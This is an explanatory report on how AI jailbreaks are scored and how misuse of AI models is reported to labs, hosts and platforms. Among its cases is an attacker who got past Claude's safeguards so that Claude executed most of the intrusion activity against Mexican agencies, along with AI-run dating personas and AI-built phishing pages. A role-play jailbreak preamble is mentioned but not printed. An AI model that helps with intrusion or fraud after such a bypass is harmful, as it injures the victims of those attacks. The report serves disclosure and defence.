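- **Breadth** measures how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
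- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

The sum of the four scores places the jailbreak in one of five bands: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. Its staff can raise the result but can't lower it. They might raise it if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

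A jailbreak that scores 0 on capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. The scale adds scores together, so without this rule a jailbreak could earn points for being public, easy and broad even if it gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. It would then compete for attention with jailbreaks that let attackers do something new.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. It became public in December 2021. Two of Anthropic's three scenarios imagine that a jailbroken model had found the bug that month, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large, because attackers would have had a way into a great many systems that nobody was yet defending. In the third scenario, a jailbroken model does the same thing today, but the jailbreak falls to CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the bug and the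 attacker gains nothing.

The 2021 version also shows why staff need the power to raise a score. If the jailbreak could find Log4Shell and nothing else, it would score 0 for breadth. Anthropic allows a higher band when a single output is severe enough, and gives the example of a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

A CJS score can go out of date without any change to the jailbreak, so a lab would have to rescore its open reports whenever a widely available model caught up. By contrast, Log4Shell's basic CVSS score is still 10, the maximum, because it describes what the bug allows on an unpatched system. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to two decades of experience with software scores for lessons about scoring jailbreaks.

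On this scale, a jailbreak's discoverability score can be 0 if the finder reports it only privately, while the same jailbreak gets the full score if the finder publishes it. That difference accurately reflects the risk, but a discreet finder's report could end up lower in the queue than a reckless one's.

The role-play preamble would probably score CJS-0, even if Anthropic scored jailbreaks for anti-bot evasion. Sign-up bots are old, and the criminal group in Anthropic's case paid a commercial service to solve CAPTCHAs. The assistant may have saved the operator some time, and SecurityBrief New Zealand says a jailbreak can also count as severe if it saves a lot of time, expertise or resources. But Anthropic considers whether the output speeds up experts or only helps novices, and a sign-up script is unlikely to speed up an expert much.

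This is a reasonable way to rank defects in a safeguard, but it would be a poor way to rank misuse reports, because the review program can cheat thousands of buyers with ten-year-old techniques. The preamble could still deserve a high score if it also got Claude to write malware. The analyst shouldn't test that without permission, but can mention the possibility and leave the testing to Anthropic.

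0DIN, a bounty program for AI models, uses a different scale that would rate the preamble as more serious. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by adding up four terms, according to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*.

0DIN awards up to 2.5 points for the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects and up to 1.5 for the share of tested models. It awards up to 3 points each for how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous its output is. A jailbreak that works on every model tested therefore receives at least 4 points, regardless of what it produces. Anthropic's breadth axis counts the tasks a jailbreak works on, not the vendors it affects. 0DIN's count is more useful to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has to decide how many companies to contact, but capability gain probably matters more to a lab deciding whether to worry about its own model.

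### Why the scopes are narrow

When OpenAI first launched a bug bounty, it excluded model safety problems because they are not discrete bugs that can simply be fixed, and they often need extensive research, according to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, which reproduces the early rules. The 2026 program's demand for discrete remediation steps follows the same reasoning. A bounty works best when staff can confirm a problem, pay for it and close the report. The biological programs make this possible by testing whether a prompt gets the model to answer the five questions, so OpenAI can pay for a successful prompt without first knowing how to repair the model.

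Staff time is another reason, and AI has made it scarcer. A language model can write a convincing report about a nonexistent bug faster than an engineer can read it. If 95 of every 100 reports are wrong and each takes half an hour to check, staff spend more than 47 hours on bad reports to find five real bugs. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI, and it requires finders to validate every vulnerability themselves. Finders can still use AI, as long as the bug is real and the proof of concept works.

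Accurate reports can also pile up, because people with similar tools find the same bugs. Anthropic warned that it would probably close many reports about one weakness in its coding tool, Claude Code, as duplicates while it worked on a broader fix. SecurityWeek reported that Google had temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its reward program for open-source software, and that it was restructuring its bounties to focus on complex memory-safety bugs. Both changes would make sense if Google was receiving too many easy findings, though it may have had other reasons.

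OpenAI responded in November by letting reports with a reliable proof of concept earn a multiple of the base reward. Pogorelec explains that these reports help engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. The company also relies less on unsolicited reports. Its engineers use its own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, and it has invited researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, to attack its defenses with those models.

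These filters suit software bugs, but applying them to misuse reports would be harmful. The analyst can't offer a working proof of concept without posting more fake reviews. A second report about the same scam may come from a new victim with new evidence, so a lab shouldn't discard it as a duplicate. Even an AI-written report may be worth reading if it contains a real account name and the time of a real post.

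Labs also have a good reason not to pay for misuse reports, because someone could build a scam site with one account and collect a reward for reporting it from another. Some companies have still offered bounties for reports of abuse by third parties. A lab could reduce the risk by paying only when it can confirm from its own logs that the person reporting the misuse isn't the person behind it. That would be hard to confirm reliably when the person behind it uses stolen access keys, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's earlier case did.

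### Secrecy and neglected harms

The case for secrecy is strongest for the largest bounties, because a universal jailbreak for biological questions is dangerous to publish even after a partial fix. But the non-disclosure agreements cover much more than the prompt. A participant in Anthropic's program can't disclose that a universal jailbreak existed, how long it worked or whether the company fixed it. The program's terms allow Anthropic to use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely.

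Outsiders therefore have little way of checking a lab's claim that it has fixed a problem. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who described seven jailbreaks in July with colleagues from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. The jailbreaks drew out instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on enriching uranium, among other things. Two of them worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried one again and found that the same prompts still worked. He also says the company didn't answer his messages about it.

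This is only the researcher's account, and a prompt that works again doesn't prove that Anthropic did nothing, since the company may have lowered the success rate without reaching zero. The researcher could raise the question in public only because no agreement prevented him. If he had submitted the same jailbreaks through the invitation-only program, he would have needed Anthropic's consent to mention them, even after the company called them resolved.

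The agreements can also keep a warning from reaching other labs. In its security bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organizations. Its model safety program forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the program without consent, and the published summary includes no such exception. Yet a universal jailbreak is more likely than a bug in Anthropic's servers to work on a competitor's product. CERT/CC found that one jailbreak technique affected eight services. A finder who wants to warn other labs can ask for permission before signing, or report through a coordinator and give up the chance of a reward.

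A lab could relax these terms without publishing anything dangerous. It could announce how many universal jailbreaks participants found in a year and how long each one worked, and let finders confirm that theirs was among them. It could also let finders share the details with security staff at other labs.

The other objection is that rewards draw researchers to the problems that pay. An outside researcher can earn $50,000 for a biological jailbreak and up to $7,500 for a hijacked agent, but nothing for discovering how scammers get a model to build their websites. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose extending disclosure to flaws that don't involve security, which would give some of the neglected problems a formal process, though not necessarily a reward.

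It is reasonable for labs to pay more for jailbreaks that might assist a biological attack than for reports of scams. Such an attack could kill a great many people, and very few researchers are qualified to look for those jailbreaks, while scams are common enough that a lab can find many of them in its own logs. But these reasons don't justify giving someone who reports a live scam a weaker promise of a reply than someone who reports a software bug. Anthropic could extend its three-day acknowledgment to misuse reports without paying for them.

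## What does a lab do when told of a live abuse system?

An AI lab's threat intelligence team investigates how people abuse its models, so the analyst's report on the fake-review program should end up there. These teams work mostly in private, but in one case both the finder and the labs made public statements. That case began in early 2026, when a security startup found an attacker's saved conversations with Claude.

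### The Mexican government breaches

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found publicly accessible evidence of active or recent attacks while testing new ways to watch hackers online. According to Claims Journal, the evidence included extensive conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Gambit said an unknown attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files, government employees' credentials and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The victims it named were the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

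Gambit later published a more detailed technical report. According to the summary in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...*, the campaign hit nine agencies and lasted two and a half months, not about one month as first reported. The haul also included 15.5 million vehicle records and nearly 6 million records on properties and their owners. More than 1,000 prompts led to over 5,000 commands, and Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then processed the stolen files and produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 internal servers.

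Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It confirmed that the attacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards, though Claude still refused some requests during the campaign. OpenAI said it had also banned the attacker's accounts, but that its tools had refused attempts to break its rules.

OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports. Perhaps ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, while GPT-4.1 received stolen documents with instructions that looked like ordinary data analysis. OpenAI made the statement before Gambit published its technical report, and may not have known about that part of the operation.

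The alleged victims confirmed almost nothing. The electoral institute said it had found no breaches in recent months. The state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems and said the attack had affected only federal networks. The tax authority also dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Mexican officials said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but it isn't clear whether those breaches were part of the same attack.

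Gambit had a commercial interest in a dramatic story, since it released the findings alongside the announcement of its public launch and $61 million in funding. This is a reason to be careful with the figures, but the attack itself seems real, since both labs found accounts to ban. Neither lab's statement confirmed how much data the attacker took. The figure of 195 million taxpayer records exceeds Mexico's population of roughly 130 million, so it must include something other than living people, such as companies, the dead or duplicates.

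### Who heard about it, and when

According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Gambit recovered the material in late February 2026. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* explains that Dragos, which specializes in the security of industrial equipment, joined the investigation because Gambit wanted it to assess the threat to the water utility's control systems.

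According to Live Science, Gambit published its summary on February 24. If Dragos's date is right, Gambit had only days to study the material and contact the labs, and the labs had even less time to investigate. OpenAI thanked Gambit for its outreach in its statement, so Gambit must have contacted OpenAI before the story appeared. Anthropic's statement doesn't make clear whether the company first heard the claims from Gambit or from a reporter. Claims Journal gives no date for either contact and doesn't mention whether Gambit warned the Mexican agencies.

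The attack had apparently ended in mid-February. If so, the bans came too late to prevent the theft, although they may have interrupted whatever the attacker was working on next.

Gambit did not publish its technical report until April 10, about six weeks after the summary. The delay gave the agencies some time to fix the 20 or more vulnerabilities the attacker had exploited, whether or not that was Gambit's reason for waiting. However, the attacker could already learn from the summary that someone had read the files. An agency that first heard of the breach from the news would have had no chance to preserve evidence or change passwords before the attacker could find out.

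### From a tip to a ban

The threat intelligence team first has to find the account. People who automate their work often leave patterns that make this easier. In Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, a Bangladeshi operator used a script called "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts from Claude each time. A Kenyan operator asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time. If an outsider had found and reported either script, the team could have searched for its fixed numbers.

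The team also has to check that the tip is true, because people abuse reporting systems. Anthropic banned a group aligned with the Chinese government that had planned to use coordinated mass reporting to get journalists from the Uyghur diaspora into trouble. OpenAI says that colleagues of the user who sought ChatGPT's help against Sanae Takaichi filed abusive reports against dissidents' social media accounts. Someone could try the same thing on an AI lab to get a rival or critic banned.

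A tip can even come from the criminal. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

Once the team has confirmed the abuse, it can close the account and look for others belonging to the same people. Anthropic found 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian surveillance units, and the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29. In another case, investigators used shared infrastructure to trace one group of accounts to a second. Banning only the reported account would have left most of these operations running.

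The team can then use what it has learned to detect similar activity. Anthropic did this after two outside tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner about Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic and one from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its service. OpenAI's warning led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator. After each ban, Anthropic built automated detection based on how the user had behaved. It also updated the classifiers built into Claude after studying the 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity.

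Finally, the lab can warn others. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio also used other companies' models to edit profile pictures and to suggest replies for the real people it had mixed in with the personas. Anthropic told those companies what it had found, and gave Apple and Google the identities behind the apps in their stores. In a separate case involving data theft and extortion, Anthropic contacted victims and government authorities.

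A tip can also uncover more than the finder knew. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and ended with bans on a network of accounts, very likely based in Cambodia. The users ran romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as police officers. Their conversations also contained records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. Some of the people sending the scam messages may have been trafficked, which a target reading those messages would have had little chance of noticing. OpenAI passed information to other companies and the authorities.

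Outside tips account for a minority of the published cases. Anthropic credits them for two of the nine influence operations in its September report, and its own investigations and detection systems for the other seven. The named sources of tips in these cases are All Eyes on Wagner, OpenAI, WhatsApp and Gambit, all organizations with their own investigators. Labs may also act on tips from private individuals without saying so, but a person unknown to the lab will probably need evidence that is easy to check.

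### What to put in a misuse report

A misuse report has to help the lab find the account and show that its user did something wrong. For the fake-review program, the analyst could include the following.

| Evidence | Example | What the lab can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, with the time zone | The assistant wrote the sign-up script at 02:14 UTC on Tuesday | Narrow the search to accounts active at that time |
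| Account or session identifiers | The session number in the saved log | Go directly to the conversation, if the lab still has it |
| Exact prompts | The request for the script, copied word for word | Search for the same wording, including in other accounts |
| Generated files | The script's name and a distinctive passage of its code | Match the file to an answer from the model |
| Signs of harm | Links to five fake reviews and the accounts that posted them | Rule out an honest website test |

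The signs of harm may be the most valuable part of a report, because the lab often can't see them. In the dating-app case, the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation showed that customers thought they were paying to talk to real people. Someone who had seen both the app's advertising and its instructions to Claude could have explained the fraud in a few sentences.

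The analyst should also explain in the report how they found the server, and separate what they are sure of from what they are only guessing. If more than one model appears in the sessions, each company should get a copy of the relevant part.

Speed matters because the lab may not keep the conversations. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the lab doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a system that combines these agreements with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitoring may catch abuse as it happens, but staff who receive a tip a month later may have no stored conversations to search, and the finder's copy of a prompt could be the only one left.

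### What to leave on the server

An exposed server may also hold things the analyst shouldn't copy, such as buyers' addresses, passwords or scans of identity documents that the operator used to verify accounts. The copies can leak too, and the lab doesn't need them to find the user. In the Mexican case, the time and wording of a prompt would help Anthropic trace an account, but a stranger's tax file wouldn't.

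The analyst can describe the files instead of sending them, for example as "a folder named 'verified', containing about 4,000 files that appear to be passport scans." The lab can then judge how serious the case is, and the authorities or the victims have enough information to ask for more. If the lab wants a particular file, it can explain why and arrange a secure way to send it.

Attackers paste stolen material into their prompts, so the analyst should read each saved session before forwarding it and black out victims' names, addresses and passwords. OpenAI does the same in its own publications, such as its February 2026 report, which reproduces redacted versions of a scammer's letter to a victim and a status report listing targets.

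An access key for an AI service is both evidence and a working password, so the analyst shouldn't test it or paste it into an ordinary email. The key's last few characters and the location of the file may be enough for the lab to identify and cancel it. Canceling the key could also help an innocent customer it was stolen from. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations at the customer's expense.

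### What the lab can't see or stop

The Mexican attacker split the work between two companies' models, so neither company's records contained the whole operation. Anthropic could see the break-ins that the attacker ran through Claude, while OpenAI could see GPT-4.1 processing the results. Gambit was better placed than either lab to connect the two because it had the attacker's own files.

A banned user can also come back. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to its models. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform and had changed it to send biology requests to other, more permissive models. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts connected with the platform as it finds them.

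Something similar may have happened after the Mexican breaches. Palo Alto Networks discusses Gambit's findings alongside a June 2026 campaign in which attackers again used several models to solve technical problems. These attackers, whoever they were, still had access to AI after the February bans.

Bans still hinder the operator. A new account takes time and money to set up, and the lab may recognize the same habits when the operator returns. A ban wouldn't stop the fake-review program, but it would make the program harder to repair when the marketplace changes its sign-up page.

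### What the finder learns afterwards

Gambit got only brief public answers, even though national agencies were among the victims and reporters were asking questions. In their statements, the labs didn't say how many accounts the attacker had used, for how long, or when they were closed. They also didn't say whether either lab had contacted the Mexican agencies. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 but doesn't include the Mexican breaches. An analyst with a tip about fake reviews can expect to hear less than Gambit did.

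Outsiders who read the labs' reports have a similar problem. The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that Anthropic had again published claims that "cannot be verified". One post is weak evidence of a wider complaint, but Live Science reported that experts were divided over Anthropic's November 2025 claim that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude against 30 targets.

Security firms usually answer such doubts by publishing indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web domains, server addresses and file names that defenders can look for in their own systems. Anthropic's September report includes them for many of its cases. For the dating apps, it lists domains, a proxy server's address and the names of app packages, so anyone investigating a suspicious dating app can check for a match. OpenAI says it shared indicators from the Cambodian scams with industry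 partners and authorities, but its public account lists none, so someone who has lost money to a fake gold-trading site can't use it to find out whether the same network was responsible.

Labs have some good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic left the app-store identities and the methods for evading store review out of its published list and sent them directly to Apple and Google, which could act on them. Other scammers might have copied the methods if they had been published. In its biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions, countries, agents and techniques. It explained that the people involved were working scientists, that it wasn't accusing them of intending harm, and that naming them could put them at risk.

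Publishing an indicator can also warn the operator. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Such a group could immediately use a public list of its file names, although Anthropic still named several of the group's programs.

These reasons for keeping details from the public apply less to a finder who already has the operator's files. A lab could tell the analyst whether it had found a matching account and whether it had warned the marketplace, without identifying the customer. The analyst should ask about both in the first message.

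## When should the targeted platform or the host be told?

In mid-2025, researchers at Okta, which handles logins for other businesses, found criminals using an AI tool called v0 to make fake sign-in pages. Such pages send any password typed into them to the criminals, a fraud known as phishing. The tool builds web pages from written requests and belongs to Vercel, which also hosts websites. The fakes imitated several brands, including one of Okta's customers, according to De la Hoz's *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (2025). At least one copied Okta's own login page, according to Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds*.

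Okta's researchers asked v0 to "build a copy of the website login.okta.com", and it made a convincing copy. This showed that v0 would comply with a plain request, but not that it had made any particular fake login page. Okta told Vercel, sent its customers a security advisory and gave the story to Axios. Vercel blocked the pages Okta had identified, and the two companies began working on a way for outsiders to report similar pages. Okta had no evidence that the criminals had captured any passwords.

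Vercel could act quickly because it supplied the AI tool and ran the servers. It could take a page offline without first working out which model had written it, then look for the account behind it. The analyst in the fake-review case has to contact a lab and a host separately.

Neither Okta nor Axios gave the date of Okta's first message, so it isn't clear how quickly Vercel acted. During the weeks Okta spent investigating, its researchers saw criminals use v0 to make new sites imitating other technology companies. A finder who completes an investigation before telling the host gives criminals more time to do this.

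### Removing pages one at a time

Ten months later, Cofense, which sells defenses against phishing, reported that abuse of Vercel had increased significantly. *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026) described fake job interviews with Nike and Adidas that led to fake Facebook or Google logins. The size of the increase is hard to judge because Cofense's chart covers all the Vercel use it had seen since 2022, not just pages made with v0. But DeHarty argues convincingly that the abuse persists because someone who loses a page can reuse the same prompt to make another, and a free account is enough to start.

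Scammers can rebuild quickly when a takedown leaves their shared equipment in place. *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a retail scam with more than 1,200 look-alike web addresses, all leading to a single IP address. Reporting a single shop might remove only that shop, but a host given the IP address has a chance to find them all.

Even the server may be replaceable. Sicuranext's *Operation Fashion Weak* (2026) describes how a phishing email led the security firm to a server that had been used to build more than a thousand fake shops and had collected almost 10,000 credit card details. On October 13, 2026, Sicuranext checked the 569 addresses still on record. An e-commerce platform had suspended 89 of them, but 211 still showed a shop. The operators' fastest builds took under 15 minutes, and their kit would also work on another server.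 The code came from DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, so there may have been no AI account to close.

Lovable, another AI app builder that hosts what its users make, removed more than individual pages after a report. *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, by the security firm Proofpoint, describes a fake UPS site that collected card details and came from a Lovable project named "ups-flow-harvester". Anyone could copy the project and change the branding with a prompt. Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it. Lovable also matched Proofpoint's findings to a group of phishing sites its own staff had discovered, and took down hundreds of domains the same week.

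In July 2025, Lovable began checking users' requests in real time and scanning published sites every day. The effect of these checks is uncertain. Trend Micro saw a new spike in phishing sites with fake CAPTCHAs in August, but it described the trend for Lovable, Vercel and Netlify together, so abuse on Lovable could still have fallen.

### What the targeted platform can do

The marketplace in the analyst's example can take steps that an AI lab can't take on its behalf. Besides removing the fake accounts and reviews, it can search for other accounts with the same network addresses or identity documents, correct the seller's rating and refund buyers. Akamai's *Fraud and Abuse Report 2025* (2025) advises businesses facing malicious bots to prepare ways to disable accounts, end login sessions and warn affected customers, and to preserve logs in a form that courts will accept.

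Facebook used this kind of control in 2018, after a researcher found that the quiz site NameTests was exposing users' Facebook data to other websites. According to Security Affairs, Facebook canceled the access tokens that let NameTests read the data of everyone who had signed up. Users had to give permission again before the app could continue.

The targeted platform can also block an attack, regardless of which model wrote the code. Okta recommends a login method that works only at the web address where the user enrolled, so even a perfect copy of the page at another address can't steal the login. Okta sells such a product, but the reasoning is sound. It also applies to pages made with the v0 copies Okta found on GitHub, which Vercel can't switch off. Similarly, if the marketplace stops accepting reused CAPTCHA solutions, the review bot will have trouble opening accounts even after its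 operator changes assistants.

A target and a host can do more together. In September 2025, Cloudflare removed hundreds of domains and accounts belonging to the phishing service RaccoonO365, in coordination with a civil lawsuit Microsoft had filed in late August. Removing them at the same time gave the operator less opportunity to move customers from a blocked site to a working one.

### Abuse desks and Digital Services Act notices

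Hosts usually have an abuse desk, a team that handles complaints about customers. A company's security contact deals with weaknesses in the company's own systems. The analyst should therefore report the CAPTCHA bug to the marketplace's security contact and the fake accounts to its fraud or abuse team. The analyst should also send the host's abuse desk the server's address and evidence that the program is running. Replit, another AI app builder, has separate routes for vulnerabilities and copyright claims, and invites security firms to arrange automated phishing reports.

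In its *Phishing/Fraud Report*, Lovable asks for the fraudulent address, a description and evidence such as screenshots. The company says it acts within 24 hours on confirmed violations, but this does not specify how long confirmation takes. Logs are more useful for attacks that leave no page to look at. A sample report from ZAP-Hosting about attempted break-ins includes the number of attempts, the number of source addresses and a few log lines.

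Outside reports make a difference. In figures published under the EU's Digital Services Act, Vercel counted 8,460 phishing reports that led it to remove or restrict something, including 4,609 from outside the company. The figures leave out reports that led to no action and don't show how long reporters waited.

Some people waited weeks for Vercel to act on their reports. dbabbitt-6465 (2025), in *What has to happen for Vercel to eliminate phishing pages*, complained that a security team's reports had been pending since May 30. On July 7, six of the eight pages were still online, and a Vercel employee apologized for the delay. Six days earlier, Okta had announced that Vercel had blocked the pages Okta had reported.

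*Active Financial Phishing Sites on Vercel* (afccnewcontacts-3397, 2025), a forum post from December, reported that two fake Banco de Bogotá pages had been online for more than 35 days despite earlier reports. Vercel announced a takedown two days after the post. People who get prompt replies have little reason to post on a forum, so these complaints can't establish a typical wait, but they do show that an abuse desk can leave a phishing page online for weeks.

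The number of reports is one cause of delay. As Cloudflare's business grew, it found that having staff examine every phishing complaint was unsustainable, so it began automating the assessments. A host's priorities can also delay a response. GitLab's *Trust & Safety Team* defines urgent abuse as a threat to GitLab's own service or a serious legal, financial or reputational risk to the company. A host with similar priorities might put the fake-review program low in its queue, so the analyst should state early in the report that the program is deceiving buyers now and may be breaking the law.

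Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), hosting companies that serve the EU must let anyone send a notice about content the sender considers illegal. The notice should give the content's exact location and explain why it is illegal. The host must acknowledge the notice, make a timely decision and tell the sender the result, but the Act doesn't set a number of days. A host that ignores a notice of plainly illegal content can lose its legal protection from liability for that content.

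EU consumer law bans fake reviews, so a DSA notice would suit the reviews on the marketplace. The program on the server is less clearly illegal content, so the analyst might do better to argue that it breaks the host's terms of service. Akamai's *Report Illegal Content under EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* accepts complaints on either ground.

That form also has a box for trusted flaggers, organizations that a national regulator has recognized as expert in spotting some type of illegal content. Online platforms, including marketplaces, generally have to prioritize notices from trusted flaggers, but a company that only rents out servers may not have to. Individuals can't become trusted flaggers, but the analyst could ask one to submit the notice. Some hosts also have informal arrangements with reporters they trust. The security team waiting for Vercel said it already had one with Cloudflare,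 Namecheap and OVH.

### Companies that pay for reports of abuse

Facebook began paying for some abuse reports in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data through a quiz app. *Data Abuse Bounty* (Greene, 2018) offered rewards to people with first-hand knowledge and proof that an app had passed on users' data to be sold, stolen or used for scams or political influence. The app didn't have to exploit a security flaw, so this program is closer to a bounty for misuse reports than anything OpenAI or Anthropic offers.

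Researchers told Facebook that OneAudience, a data analytics company, was paying app developers to include code that collected users' data. Romero (2020), in *Taking Action Against Platform Abuse*, says that Facebook responded by disabling apps and demanding an audit, then sued when OneAudience wouldn't cooperate. In a 2021 settlement, OneAudience agreed to be audited, pay damages and accept a permanent ban from Facebook.

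Meta's *Data Abuse Bounty Program* was still inviting reports in April 2026, under rules last updated in 2024. The abuse must involve more than 10,000 users, and Meta must not already know about it. Meta pays after its investigation, which can take several months or longer. The rules forbid people to send the misused data unless Meta asks for it.

In December 2021, Meta began rewarding reports of scraping, the automated collection of data from its services. Gurfinkel (2021) announced in *Expanding Our Bug Bounty Program to Address Scraping* that Meta would pay selected researchers who found ways around its limits on scraping. Anyone who found an exposed collection of scraped data could direct a reward to charity, and Meta would match it.

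| Type of report to Meta | What qualifies | Reward | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data abuse by apps | Misuse affecting more than 10,000 users | Average of $500 for leaked or misused access tokens, $1,600 for misused data and $37,250 for malicious code in apps | Open |
| Scraped data | At least 100,000 users' records at launch; now more than 100,000, with evidence of active misuse | At least $500 at launch, paid to charity | Accepted as an exception to a general ban on scraping reports |
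| Scraping bugs | Ways to collect data on a larger scale than Meta intended | At least $500 at launch, paid in cash | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because Meta (2025) said it had merged some special programs into its main bounty and ended others, without naming them. According to Meta's scope page, the main bounty excludes spam and social engineering (tricking people), so someone who reports a bot posting fake reviews on Facebook would probably not be paid.

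The charity rule would be the easiest for an AI lab to copy. Gurfinkel explained that Meta donated the rewards for scraped data to avoid encouraging scraping. The same rule would stop scammers from profiting by reporting their own sites. But a donation doesn't help a researcher who needs to make a living from this work.

Meta's 10,000-user threshold would be harder for a lab to adopt, because a lab usually can't count the victims. The lab could instead reward reports that lead it to a group of accounts it didn't know about, something it can confirm from its own logs. It should ban the accounts as soon as it confirms the abuse, even if deciding on the reward takes months.

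A lab would also have to sort through many poor reports. Meta's bounties attracted around 13,000 submissions in 2025, and almost 800 (about 6%) were valid. A lab could start with experienced investigators, much as Meta has in a pilot that gives selected research teams engineering support to study abuse. The ordinary misuse mailbox would have to stay open to everyone else, since a victim with a useful screenshot is unlikely to be one of those investigators.

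### When telling the target can backfire

The targeted platform may take too long to act. The researcher who found the NameTests problem reported it to Facebook on April 22, 2018, according to Cyware. A month later, Facebook was still investigating and NameTests was still exposing data. NameTests had fixed the problem by June 25, about nine weeks after the report. In *Taken a Quiz Lately?*, Reints (2018) put the number of exposed users at 120 million.

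A platform may also deny the problem, as several alleged victims of the Mexican breaches did, or threaten the finder with legal action. It might delete the fake accounts before anyone has saved the evidence that links them. A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale has some reason to settle the matter quietly.

Telling the host has a different risk, because the host may pass the complaint on to its customer. Akamai warns people who use its abuse forms that it may share the details they provide with the customer they report. Vercel said it had passed requests from EU governments on to its users, who resolved them. Passing on a complaint makes sense when a criminal has broken into an honest customer's website, because the customer needs to know. In the fake-review case, it could reveal who complained and give the operator time to copy the program and wipe the server.

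The analyst can reduce these risks without delaying the reports. Before sending anything, the analyst should save the evidence and note when and where each item appeared. The analyst can then send all the reports on the same day. The analyst should ask the host to preserve the server's contents before contacting the customer, and to keep the analyst's name confidential. Since the host may ignore both requests, the analyst could report from a work address set up for the purpose and leave out personal details. If the host seems to be working with the operator, the analyst should instead contact the company that supplies the host's network connection.

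## Can one report reach everyone who needs it?

The analyst now has to write two messages to the lab, one to the host and one to the marketplace, and more if the preamble works on other companies' models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling out forms.

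The finder has to do this work because recipients rarely pass reports on. A lab that learns of a jailbreak has little commercial reason to warn its rivals, even if their models probably have the same weakness. FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system mentioned earlier, is meant to solve this problem by letting the finder fill in one form and choose who should receive it. It suits the preamble but is a poor fit for the review program. When it launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations.

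### Twelve systems and five problems

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting problems with AI. OpenAI runs two of them, and Anthropic and Google run one each. The other eight belong to security organizations, public databases and other bodies that collect reports about any company's AI. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, including 14 academics, nine people who worked for AI developers and four who worked for bodies that coordinate disclosure.

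Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. People who do find a form may struggle to learn what will happen to their report. Of the 12 systems, nine have a way to make reports public, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organizations. Only three let people report anonymously. Anthropic's form was one of the three when it was examined in July 2025, but Anthropic has since closed its older disclosure program, so the number may now be lower.

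The systems also differ in what they accept. Some take only reports of vulnerabilities and others only reports of incidents, and their categories of harm don't match. A finder has to read each organization's rules closely and may still be unsure whether a report qualifies.

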